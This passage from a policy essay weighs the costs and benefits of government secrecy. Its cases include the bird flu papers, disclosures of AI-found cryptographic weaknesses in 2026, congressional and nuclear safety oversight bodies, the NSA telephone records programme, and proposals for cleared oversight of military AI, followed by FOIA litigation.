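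In practice *B* depends on *k*, because a repair is worth more if an adversary already knows about the flaw. A higher *k* therefore raises the benefit of publishing as well as lowering the risk it adds. The answer also changes with time, because publishing after most waterworks have made the repair would add much less to the chance of an attack.

The inputs are usually too uncertain for the formula to settle a close case. If the added chance of an attack is between 1 and 10 percentage points, the cost of publishing the flaw at the original *k* ranges from $1.2 million to $12 million. But people can still use the formula to see which estimates to debate and who is likely to know the answers. An intelligence agency can best estimate what the adversary knows and would do. Engineers and regulators know more about how many operators would make the repair and how much harm it would prevent, so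 an intelligence agency that decides alone will probably estimate *B* badly.

### Adding thirty inspectors to ten thousand insiders

Officials can also estimate how much each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, so the expected number of leaks is one a year. Clearing 30 inspectors with the same individual chance raises this to 1.003, an increase of 0.3 per cent. The percentage increase would be the same at any leak rate that insiders and inspectors share, but it would be much higher for a closely held secret. If only 50 people knew, 30 inspectors would raise expected leaks by 60 per cent, and officials would have a good reason to send two inspectors instead.

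Inspectors may leak at a different rate from other insiders, and each of their leaks may reveal more. Most insiders work in one compartment, but inspectors see across compartments, so a foreign intelligence service might try harder to recruit them. If a leak by an inspector did 20 times as much damage as a leak by an ordinary insider, the 30 inspectors would add 6 per cent to the expected damage. If they were also five times as likely to leak, they would add 30 per cent.

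Inspectors can also prevent leaks by finding unlocked safes, shared passwords and people with access they no longer need. In the original example, inspectors who prevented just 1 per cent of leaks by existing insiders would more than offset the leaks they added. The government can lower the risk further by having inspectors read files on site, so that no inspector's office holds material from every compartment.

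Historical cases don't show the true rates. Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed American agents to Moscow, were both insiders, but nearly everyone who knows secrets is an insider.

### When harmless pieces combine

Courts use the term "mosaic theory" for the argument that individually harmless facts can be dangerous together. An adversary might compare job advertisements, delivery records and planning applications and work out what a factory makes, even if it is closed to outsiders and no single document reveals its product.

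There is a real danger that someone will assemble a secret from available pieces. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, worked out the basic arrangement of a hydrogen bomb from public literature, plant tours and interviews. The government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. But the example also weakens the argument for withholding more pieces, because a foreign weapons laboratory with trained physicists could have done the same work.

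In a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen accepted that the mosaic theory is essentially valid but criticised how agencies had used it in freedom of information cases, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An agency can say that an unknown adversary might combine a fact with other unknown facts, and nobody can prove that this will not happen. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

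In 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people detained after the September 11 attacks. The majority accepted that a full list could help terrorists work out how the investigation was going. The dissenting judge, David Tatel, thought his colleagues had deferred too much to the government's predictions.

Agencies could sometimes test a mosaic claim, which holds that a fact would help an adversary when combined with other information. They could give two teams of analysts the same public material, give one team the disputed fact as well, and compare how far each team gets. The test would not reproduce an adversary's secret sources, but it would be better evidence than an official's assurance. Defenders also need to combine facts, as the staff who stored uranium at Oak Ridge needed to.

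### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups funded by the US government altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but more than half of those with a confirmed infection had died.

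The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It thought the potential harm was unusually large. It also wanted public health officials and researchers who needed the details to get them privately, which is Swire's information-sharing case.

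Nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the details or how recipients would keep them secret. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts and officials, many of them influenza specialists, who concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them quickly.

The board reconsidered in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less lethal than many people had assumed, since ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help laboratories spot dangerous viruses in birds. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed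 publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The board had lowered its estimate of *a* and raised its estimate of *B*. These were reasonable grounds for changing its mind, though it relied heavily on the researchers for the new information. It had also lost the intermediate option, so it had to choose between full publication and something close to suppression.

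Laboratories have since checked bird viruses for these mutations, and there is no publicly known case of anyone using the papers to cause harm. This does not prove that the majority was right. If publication had created a one in a thousand chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the pandemic would probably not have happened yet, but the expected toll would still be 10,000 deaths a year.

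### Does openness make a country stronger?

Weighing disclosures one at a time may miss harm that secrecy causes gradually. In the 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness", the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy weakens a country's technology over the years. Outside experts cannot correct mistakes in a secret project, so people inside it settle technical disputes by rank and influence. Secrecy also makes waste and corruption more likely by hiding them. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time in an emergency. He thought the Manhattan Project had succeeded because its scientists brought the habits of open science with them.

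The US Navy's A-12 stealth aircraft suggests that secrecy can hurt defenders by limiting review. It was a special access programme, so few people could review it. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was going reasonably well. Within weeks the contractors admitted that they would be late and over budget, and Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, after the government had spent more than $2 billion. But the Air Force had successfully developed the F-117 stealth aircraft under similar secrecy.

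Cryptography provides a better test because secret agencies and open researchers worked on the same problems. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. US academics reinvented it a few years later and published it, and it became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in 1997, and by then Britain had gained little from being first. However, designers at IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, well over a decade before academics published it around 1990. They used it to strengthen the US government's standard cipher without explaining why, which protected users while keeping the technique secret.

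This is good evidence that secrecy slows the spread of useful ideas and can hide failure. It does not support Kantrowitz's stronger claim that secret institutions steadily decay, since the NSA was ahead of the academics more than twenty years after it was founded. Comparing countries does not settle the question either. The Soviet Union was more secretive than the United States and fell behind in many technologies, but it also had a planned economy and punished dissent. Companies also develop many successful products in secret, although their customers can tell them when they have failed.

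### What AI companies found about cryptography in late 2026

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for years partly because few people could discover it. AI models may make such discoveries more common. Anthropic reported on 28 July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped improve an attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. The next day, HAWK's developers withdrew it from the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Disclosure was effective and caused little disruption in this case, since no production system needed to change.

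On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, a kind of mathematics used in newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained that the advantage appears only at sizes far larger than real systems use. He advised organisations already using the affected standards to do nothing, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes.

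Before publishing, Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. Rumours that an AI company had broken RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption, spread anyway. The day before publication, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims and advise on disclosure. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that the group later described the computation needed for Anthropic's attack as "galactic". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had read a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public.

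OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Avoiding these problems lowers the chance that OpenAI will find a weakness and accidentally leak it, but someone less careful may find the same weakness first.

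In a separate and vaguer disclosure on 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said that several AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The official would not name the companies behind it. By early December, nobody had publicly identified the weakness or shown how serious it was.

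The official messages were hard to interpret. The NSA said the new discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat", and told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In the joint statement, the three offices found no "immediate and widespread threat", and the White House repeated that assessment on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, so the statements do not strictly conflict. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible", and bitcoin fell to a two-year low, according to *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (The Korea Times, 2026).

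On Swire's model there is a reasonable case for this partial disclosure, because organisations can replace their encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, while an attacker would need the details. But without those details, companies with limited staff cannot tell which systems to replace first. The hints may also help attackers, since a capable one with a good AI model now has some idea where to look. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was vulnerable.

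Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attacks and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. Evidence that a model had tried and failed to break a cipher might have calmed some of the speculation, though it would also have saved attackers some wasted effort. Keeping the weakness secret can at best give people time to change their encryption before someone else finds it. Even a quick change would not protect messages that an adversary has already copied to decrypt later.

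## Regulators and legislators with access to secrets

Sharing a secret with a cleared regulator, committee or court is the main alternative to publishing it or leaving it with the people who run the programme. This oversight works only if the body can find the programme's mistakes and get officials to correct them.

An overseer of a secret programme needs a legal right to its records, because otherwise the programme's officials choose what the overseer sees. Its staff need clearances and enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing from a file. It has to be independent, since someone with a stake in the programme's success may raise no objections even after reading everything. It also needs a way to compel a response, though not necessarily the power to give orders. Even a minister who only has to answer a warning in writing will find it harder to ignore. The overseer also needs some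 way to tell the public that a problem exists, even if the details stay secret. Otherwise officials can disregard its warnings with few political consequences.

Three American arrangements and one British one have met these requirements to different degrees.

| | Right to records | Cleared technical staff | Independence | Power to compel a response | Way to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
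| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (US, 1946–1977) | Strong | Small expert staff | Weak in practice | Strong, through laws and budgets | Open hearings and reports |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | Strong in law, disputed in practice | Yes | Strong | Energy Secretary must answer formal recommendations | Reports to Congress; weekly site reports until 2026 |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (UK) | Strong | Yes | Limited, as part of the ministry | Can refuse authorisation | Annual reports until 2017 |
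| Eight congressional leaders (US) | Notice of covert actions | Usually none at briefings | Strong | Indirect, through funding | None |

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created Restricted Data, also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the Commission had to volunteer information. Most committees have to ask for it, which is difficult if they do not know that a programme exists. In 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty for its atomic work.

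The committee could act on what it learned. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and from 1963 it wrote the bill that authorised the Commission's whole budget. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes used this power against the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1956 the Commission let a group of power companies start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers had written that they could not yet be confident the reactor would be safe. The Commission tried to keep their report confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, publicly attacked the decision, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers to report publicly on applications to build power reactors. The committee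 also held open hearings that year on fallout from bomb tests.

Critics nevertheless accused the committee of becoming a promoter of the programme. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, often harder than the Commission or the White House did. Several, including Anderson of New Mexico and Henry Jackson of Washington, represented states with large nuclear sites. In the mid-1960s the Commission's researchers found that an accident at a large reactor could do more damage than a study published in 1957 had estimated. The Commission outlined the finding to the committee's chairman but did not release the research until 1973.

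The committee's defenders could answer that most of Congress wanted nuclear power too, and that the law told the Commission to both promote and regulate it. But other members of Congress could hardly contradict the committee, because they had not seen the evidence. In the mid-1970s, Congress gave the Commission's regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several other committees. These were less likely to all favor nuclear power, but none of them knew the subject as well.

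### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the plants and laboratories that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The President fills its five seats with the Senate's consent. The Board cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant, but the Secretary must respond publicly to its formal recommendations. According to DNFSB, its staff hold clearances, and some work permanently at the sites, where they write one-page weekly reports for publication. The public can therefore learn about a fire safety problem at a plutonium plant without learning how the plant makes bomb cores.

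In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that made the department, rather than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the judge of what the Board needed to see. The order let officials withhold drafts and other deliberative material. It also defined the public whose safety the Board protects as people outside a site's boundary, which excluded workers. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which let the Secretary of Energy refuse access only to people who lacked a clearance or did not need the information for their duties. Congress also forbade the Board to publish deliberative information, which implied that the Board was entitled to see it. The Government Accountability Office later criticised the 2018 order for trying to take decisions about access away from the Board.

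The 2020 act also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). This weakened the Board, which now loses members whenever a president is slow to replace them. It lost its quorum at the end of January 2025. When its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, Patricia Lee became the only remaining member, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported. Her term ends in October 2027.

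The staff have continued to work, and that October the Board sent the department a report on the plutonium plant at Los Alamos (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But according to The Spokesman-Review, after a year with fewer than three members the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations and can offer only nonbinding advice. Since early 2026 it has therefore lacked its main means of making the Secretary answer in public.

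### What the Board may see

The Board's regular reports to Congress show that its access declined quickly. For the first half of 2025, DNFSB (2025) reported no denials. For the second half, DNFSB (2026) reported slow responses but no formal denials. In July 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Several of these denials followed a memorandum that two senior department officials sent to field offices on 10 March 2026. In it, the officials told staff not to give the Board draft standards or "executive deliberative information". If a request might exceed the Board's authority, staff were to send it to headquarters before answering.

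The department can defend these limits by pointing out that Congress made the Board an adviser, not a regulator, and excluded the safety of atomic weapons from its functions. Many buildings at weapons sites are also outside the Board's jurisdiction because they are not defence nuclear facilities. The memorandum also said that the department must protect the executive privileges of the President and the Secretary, and officials may be franker in drafts that outsiders will not read.

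But the Board has the better case on the wording of the law. In its April reply to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the department must provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The memorandum also left out the sentence that follows the exclusion of weapons safety and entitles the Board to any information about atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The Board accepts that it does not oversee weapon design, but it does oversee how workers assemble weapons and take them apart.

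According to the Board's July report, officials did not justify any of the eight denials by saying that a foreign state might learn something. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons sites for the department, said that a safety call was only for its own staff and contractors. It called other material "pre-decisional" or beyond the Board's mission. It also withheld technical reviews supporting permanent exemptions from safety requirements for two facilities at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". Such reasons protect officials' deliberations from their overseer and would apply equally to information useless to an enemy.

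The loss of access has prevented some safety work. The Board's staff wanted to check the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. They asked for 33 documents. The NNSA held two meetings with them but paused its help in March while it considered whether the Board had authority over the subject. By July the staff still had not been able to carry out the review.

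Officials in Nevada stopped sending schedules of underground experiments with nuclear material to the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and cut off the staff's access to the site's databases. The Board disclosed these restrictions in one of its routine public reports, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). Neugeboren (2026) reported the denials to local readers in November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

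By then the Board had stopped posting many of its routine reports. It said it was working with the department on how to review them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. A review may be reasonable, because a safety report can reveal a weakness at a site. But the public cannot read most of what the Board finds while a dispute about sensitivity lasts. The White House requested $45 million for the Board for fiscal 2027, up from $42 million, so it does not appear to be trying to close the Board. However, the President had not nominated anyone to the empty seats by that summer.

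The Board had also complained in July that it could not see many of the safety directives the department was redrafting. On 13 August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in November asked the department's acting inspector general to find out which contractors had influenced the changes and whether anyone had assessed the risks.

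Congress took about nineteen months to correct the 2018 order. If Congress takes as long this time, the department will have rewritten many of its rules before the Board can advise on them.

### A regulator inside the British defence ministry

Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, covers work that civil nuclear law exempts, such as running submarine reactors. The civil regulator licenses some defence sites. The defence regulator's inspectors have security clearances and technical training, and they can attach conditions to an activity or refuse to authorise it. They are less likely than the American board to have their attendance at meetings challenged, but they work for the same ministry as the people they inspect.

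Britain's Ministry of Defence can also decide what its nuclear safety regulator tells the public. For about a decade the ministry published the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned that the submarine programme was short of experienced nuclear engineers. It stopped in 2017, citing national security. A foreign navy might use such a report to judge how many submarines Britain could keep at sea, which could justify cutting some passages. It is harder to see why the ministry had to withhold the regulator's general judgement of whether the programme was safe.

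An earlier case shows what the public can miss when the government informs only cleared people. In January 2012 instruments detected radioactivity in the cooling water of a naval test reactor at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland. The defence regulator knew, and later that year the Ministry of Defence told Scotland's environmental regulator but asked it to restrict the information to people with a need to know. The problem had hurt nobody, but most people heard of it only when the defence secretary told Parliament in March 2014.

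### Telling only eight people

American presidents must tell Congress about covert actions, in which the government hides its role in an operation abroad. They normally report to the Senate and House intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may at first tell only eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and each party's senior member on each committee. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full committees must be informed later.

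Briefing only eight members of Congress protects a secret well because few more people learn it, but it is a weak safeguard against bad decisions because the eight usually attend without staff and cannot consult colleagues. The administration of George W. Bush used a similarly small circle to brief Congress on its warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July 2003, after one of these briefings, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without advice "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy as a record of his concern. The surveillance continued, and the public first heard of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

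### The bulk telephone records programme

One part of that surveillance was a test of much fuller oversight by people with security clearances. From October 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. At first the agency relied on the President's authority alone.

In May 2006 the government obtained an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that nearly all call records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to trace a suspect's unknown contacts.

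The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court knew that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk and set limits on their use. Analysts could search the records only for phone numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been comparing new records every day with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For nearly three years the judges had relied on inaccurate descriptions from the agency they were supervising, and they learned this only because government lawyers told them. They then required the NSA to seek approval for individual searches until it had corrected the problem.

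The congressional intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the programme too. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared classified explanations for other members to read. In 2011, however, the House intelligence committee offered briefings but did not pass the explanation on to the rest of the House. Some new members may have voted without knowing it existed.

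Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, thought that section 215 did not permit bulk collection. They could not make this argument in public, because explaining how the government had interpreted the law would have revealed the programme. In May 2011 Wyden could only warn the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of the interpretation. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in Senate speeches, but the Senate could have expelled him for breaking its secrecy rules. Those rules also let the committee seek publication of classified information, even over a president's objection, but Wyden and Udall did not have a majority.

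At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct him in public. That June, newspapers published the court's order after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it.

The government defended the NSA's bulk collection programme by saying that all three branches had approved it. Presidents of both parties had run it, about fifteen judges had renewed it more than thirty times, and Congress had twice extended the law after members had been offered an explanation. This is good evidence that the NSA was not acting on its own, but weaker evidence that the public had consented. The judges had heard only from the government, some legislators knew little, and voters could not tell from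 reading section 215 how the government interpreted it. Citizens could have debated whether the law should allow bulk collection without knowing whose numbers the agency was searching for.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members hold clearances, published a report on the programme. The board had examined twelve cases in which the government said the telephone records had helped. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI could well have found him without them.

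The privacy board also concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, found the government's interpretation of the law reasonable. They also argued that the programme could be valuable even if it had not stopped an attack, for example by quickly showing that a foreign plot had no American connections.

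Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The privacy board's findings explain some of the change from 2011, but much of it probably happened because voters knew about the programme. Legislators with access to the secret had misjudged how much surveillance the public would accept. The privacy board, which also had access, did better because it could spend months on the evidence and then publish its conclusions. It had not examined the programme before the leak, partly because it had no full-time chairman until May 2013. President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it, like the nuclear safety board, without a quorum.

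### Extending cleared oversight to AI

In Just Security, Ashley Deeks suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require the executive to report how it uses such systems. She also proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff and a subcommittee for national security. The atomic committee's history supports giving legislators expert staff and a right to receive information without asking for it. It also supports giving other committees access, so that they can challenge a joint committee that becomes too favorable to the technology. With AI, even a system's programmers may not know why it recommended a particular target, so an overseer could read every record and still be unable to explain the recommendation.

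In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed a more detailed framework for legislative notification. A legislative committee would be notified within 72 hours when a government authorises an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The rule would cover systems that can start an operation without a person approving it at the time. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that officials had established who was responsible and whether the expected harm was proportionate, but it would not include the evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted finding.

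Reviewers are questioned because officials can easily send a reassuring notice about a review that barely happened. A reviewer who has to explain what they examined and answer several rounds of questions will find it harder to invent a consistent account. The paper acknowledges that it can cite no direct test of this in classified oversight.

Under existing American law, the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person abroad. For offensive cyber operations, it has to give only a quarterly briefing. A committee could therefore first learn of a cyber operation as much as three months after it began, too late to question the decision to begin it.

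Malik and colleagues also compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice now. The American law covers operations run under intelligence powers but not military ones. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can normally examine a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. Australian law excludes particular operations from its committee's work. India's defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings. Malik and colleagues based these judgements on their own reading of the statutes. They repeated the exercise with three runs of an AI model and again found that only one body could receive the notice. But the runs' ratings exactly matched theirs on only about half of the individual points, and they acknowledge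 that this is no substitute for a second human reviewer.

One proposal would borrow from Canada, where a minister can block a committee's review of a current operation only by giving reasons, and only until the operation ends. It would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that if the minister postponed the review, someone outside the executive would already have a record of the decision.

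As the framework is first described, the duty to notify arises once the government has itself determined that the responsible commander meets a legal test, so the government could avoid notifying anyone by never making that determination. The framework's proponents concede this weakness and say the law should instead attach the duty to the authorisation of a system. This would remove one excuse, but officials would still decide whether a system was autonomous, offensive and likely to affect civilians, and the committee would not know about a system they had wrongly left out. The notice could also come too late to prevent harm, because an autonomous system might finish an attack well within 72 hours.

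*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work). The project's researchers would have to report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject the training of new models. Staff who thought the project unsafe could have a representative argue their case anonymously, through a process meant to settle the dispute rather than just record it.

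Such a board would be much stronger than the nuclear safety board, which could never stop a project. But Hastings-Woodhouse counts it as part of the project's leadership, so its members might become as committed to the project as the atomic committee was to reactors. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a separate committee see the board's votes and the technical reports behind them.

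## Courts, information requests and whistleblowers

People without clearances can also challenge secrecy by requesting records, demanding them as evidence in a lawsuit, or publishing what they have worked out for themselves. In most of these disputes, a judge has to decide whether to believe officials who say disclosure would be dangerous, and the challenger may not be allowed to see their explanation.

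### Requesting a fire report

Suppose a woman who lives near a nuclear weapons laboratory asks the Department of Energy for its report on a fire there. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the department 20 working days to answer, with some extensions, though agencies often take months or years. She does not have to explain why she wants the report. If the department refuses, she can appeal to the department and then sue in federal district court, where it has to justify the refusal. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued under FOIA for documents about the 2026 AI testing framework. FOIA covers only the records of federal agencies, so nobody can use it to get a private company's own files.

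The department may withhold only what falls under one of the act's nine exemptions. Exemption 1 protects a drawing of a weapon part in the report as classified information. Exemption 3 protects material that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold. The Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data qualify, so the department could cite both exemptions for the drawing. It could cite Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, to remove a contractor's process for machining metal. Exemption 5 covers internal advice given before a decision, such as a memo on whether to penalise the contractor.

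The department must still release any part of the report that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. It might black out the drawing, the process and the advice, and release the account of how the fire started and how long the alarm took to sound.

If the woman sues, the judge can require a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. This is a list of the withheld documents or passages, with the exemption claimed for each and the reason it applies. Her lawyer can challenge a vague entry, such as one that describes forty pages only as "technical information", but cannot read the pages. The judge can read them privately, which lawyers call *in camera* inspection.

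An agency can refuse to say whether it has any records at all. The Department of Justice calls this a "Glomar" response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency then has to justify only that refusal and does not have to list any records it holds. This is sometimes necessary, because a list of files about a spy would reveal that there was one. But it also prevents the requester from finding out whether there are any records to argue over.

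### *EPA v. Mink* and the amendment of 1974

In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about Cannikin, an underground nuclear test planned for Amchitka Island in Alaska. Representative Patsy Mink asked the President to release the recommendations. When he refused, she and 32 other members of the House sued under FOIA. The government responded with a sworn statement from Under Secretary of State John Irwin that most of the nine disputed documents were classified Top Secret or Secret.

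In *Mink v. EPA* (1971), the D.C. Circuit appeals court told the trial judge to read the documents privately and look for parts that the government could safely release. The court did not want a harmless paper to become secret just because someone had attached it to a secret one. The government later conceded that officials had classified one of the documents, a letter from the White House's environmental council, only because they were going to attach it to Irwin's report.

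The government carried out the test on 6 November 1971. More than fourteen months later, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). It held that under Exemption 1 a judge could ask only whether officials had classified the documents under the President's order. The judge could not read them to check whether the classification was justified, or to separate the secret parts from the rest. The judge could read the three unclassified documents, for which the government had claimed Exemption 5, if the agency failed to show through detailed statements that they contained no separable facts.

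Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but plainly disliked it. He thought the public should know about events like a nuclear test that had divided the executive branch. But he read the act as requiring judges to accept a decision to stamp a document secret, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" that decision was.

Congress took up the problem the next year. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that any of 17,364 officials could stamp the Manhattan telephone directory Top Secret and no court could change it, according to the Congressional Record (1974). The bill before the Senate already let judges read classified records. But if the head of an agency had personally examined the records and sworn that they should stay secret, the judge would have to agree unless the decision had no reasonable basis. Muskie wanted to remove that presumption. He expected judges to give considerable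 weight to the opinions of expert officials, but he thought an agency head who could not win on the merits should lose.

Senator John Stennis, a former judge, defended the presumption, saying that an average judge knew little about the work of an agency such as the CIA and that its director was responsible for the whole operation. The Senate sided with Muskie.

President Ford (1974) vetoed the bill amending the Freedom of Information Act as "unconstitutional and unworkable", partly because of how it let judges review classified material. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified records, says he had wanted to sign it but worried about leaks and received legal advice against it. In November the House voted 371 to 31 to override the veto, and the Senate voted 65 to 27.

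Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act now covers a record only if it is "in fact properly classified", as the Department of Justice notes in its guide. A judge can therefore enforce the rules in the President's executive order on classification, including the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment. But the judge must apply the President's criteria and cannot order release just because the public would benefit.

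House and Senate negotiators partly restored the presumption that Muskie had removed. In their explanation of the final bill, they wrote that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified records. According to the Department of Justice, courts at first kept routinely accepting such statements. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit encouraged judges to inspect records even without evidence of bad faith, but kept the substantial-weight rule.

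### Why judges defer

The government usually wins lawsuits over Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. In one ruling, the D.C. Circuit said it had "consistently granted substantial deference" to officials on the harm that disclosure would do to national security. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Supreme Court History* (1985) counted nineteen Supreme Court decisions on FOIA, only one of which the government had lost. That count isn't limited to the national security exemption and includes only the few disputes that reached the Court, so it does not show how often agencies are right to withhold information.

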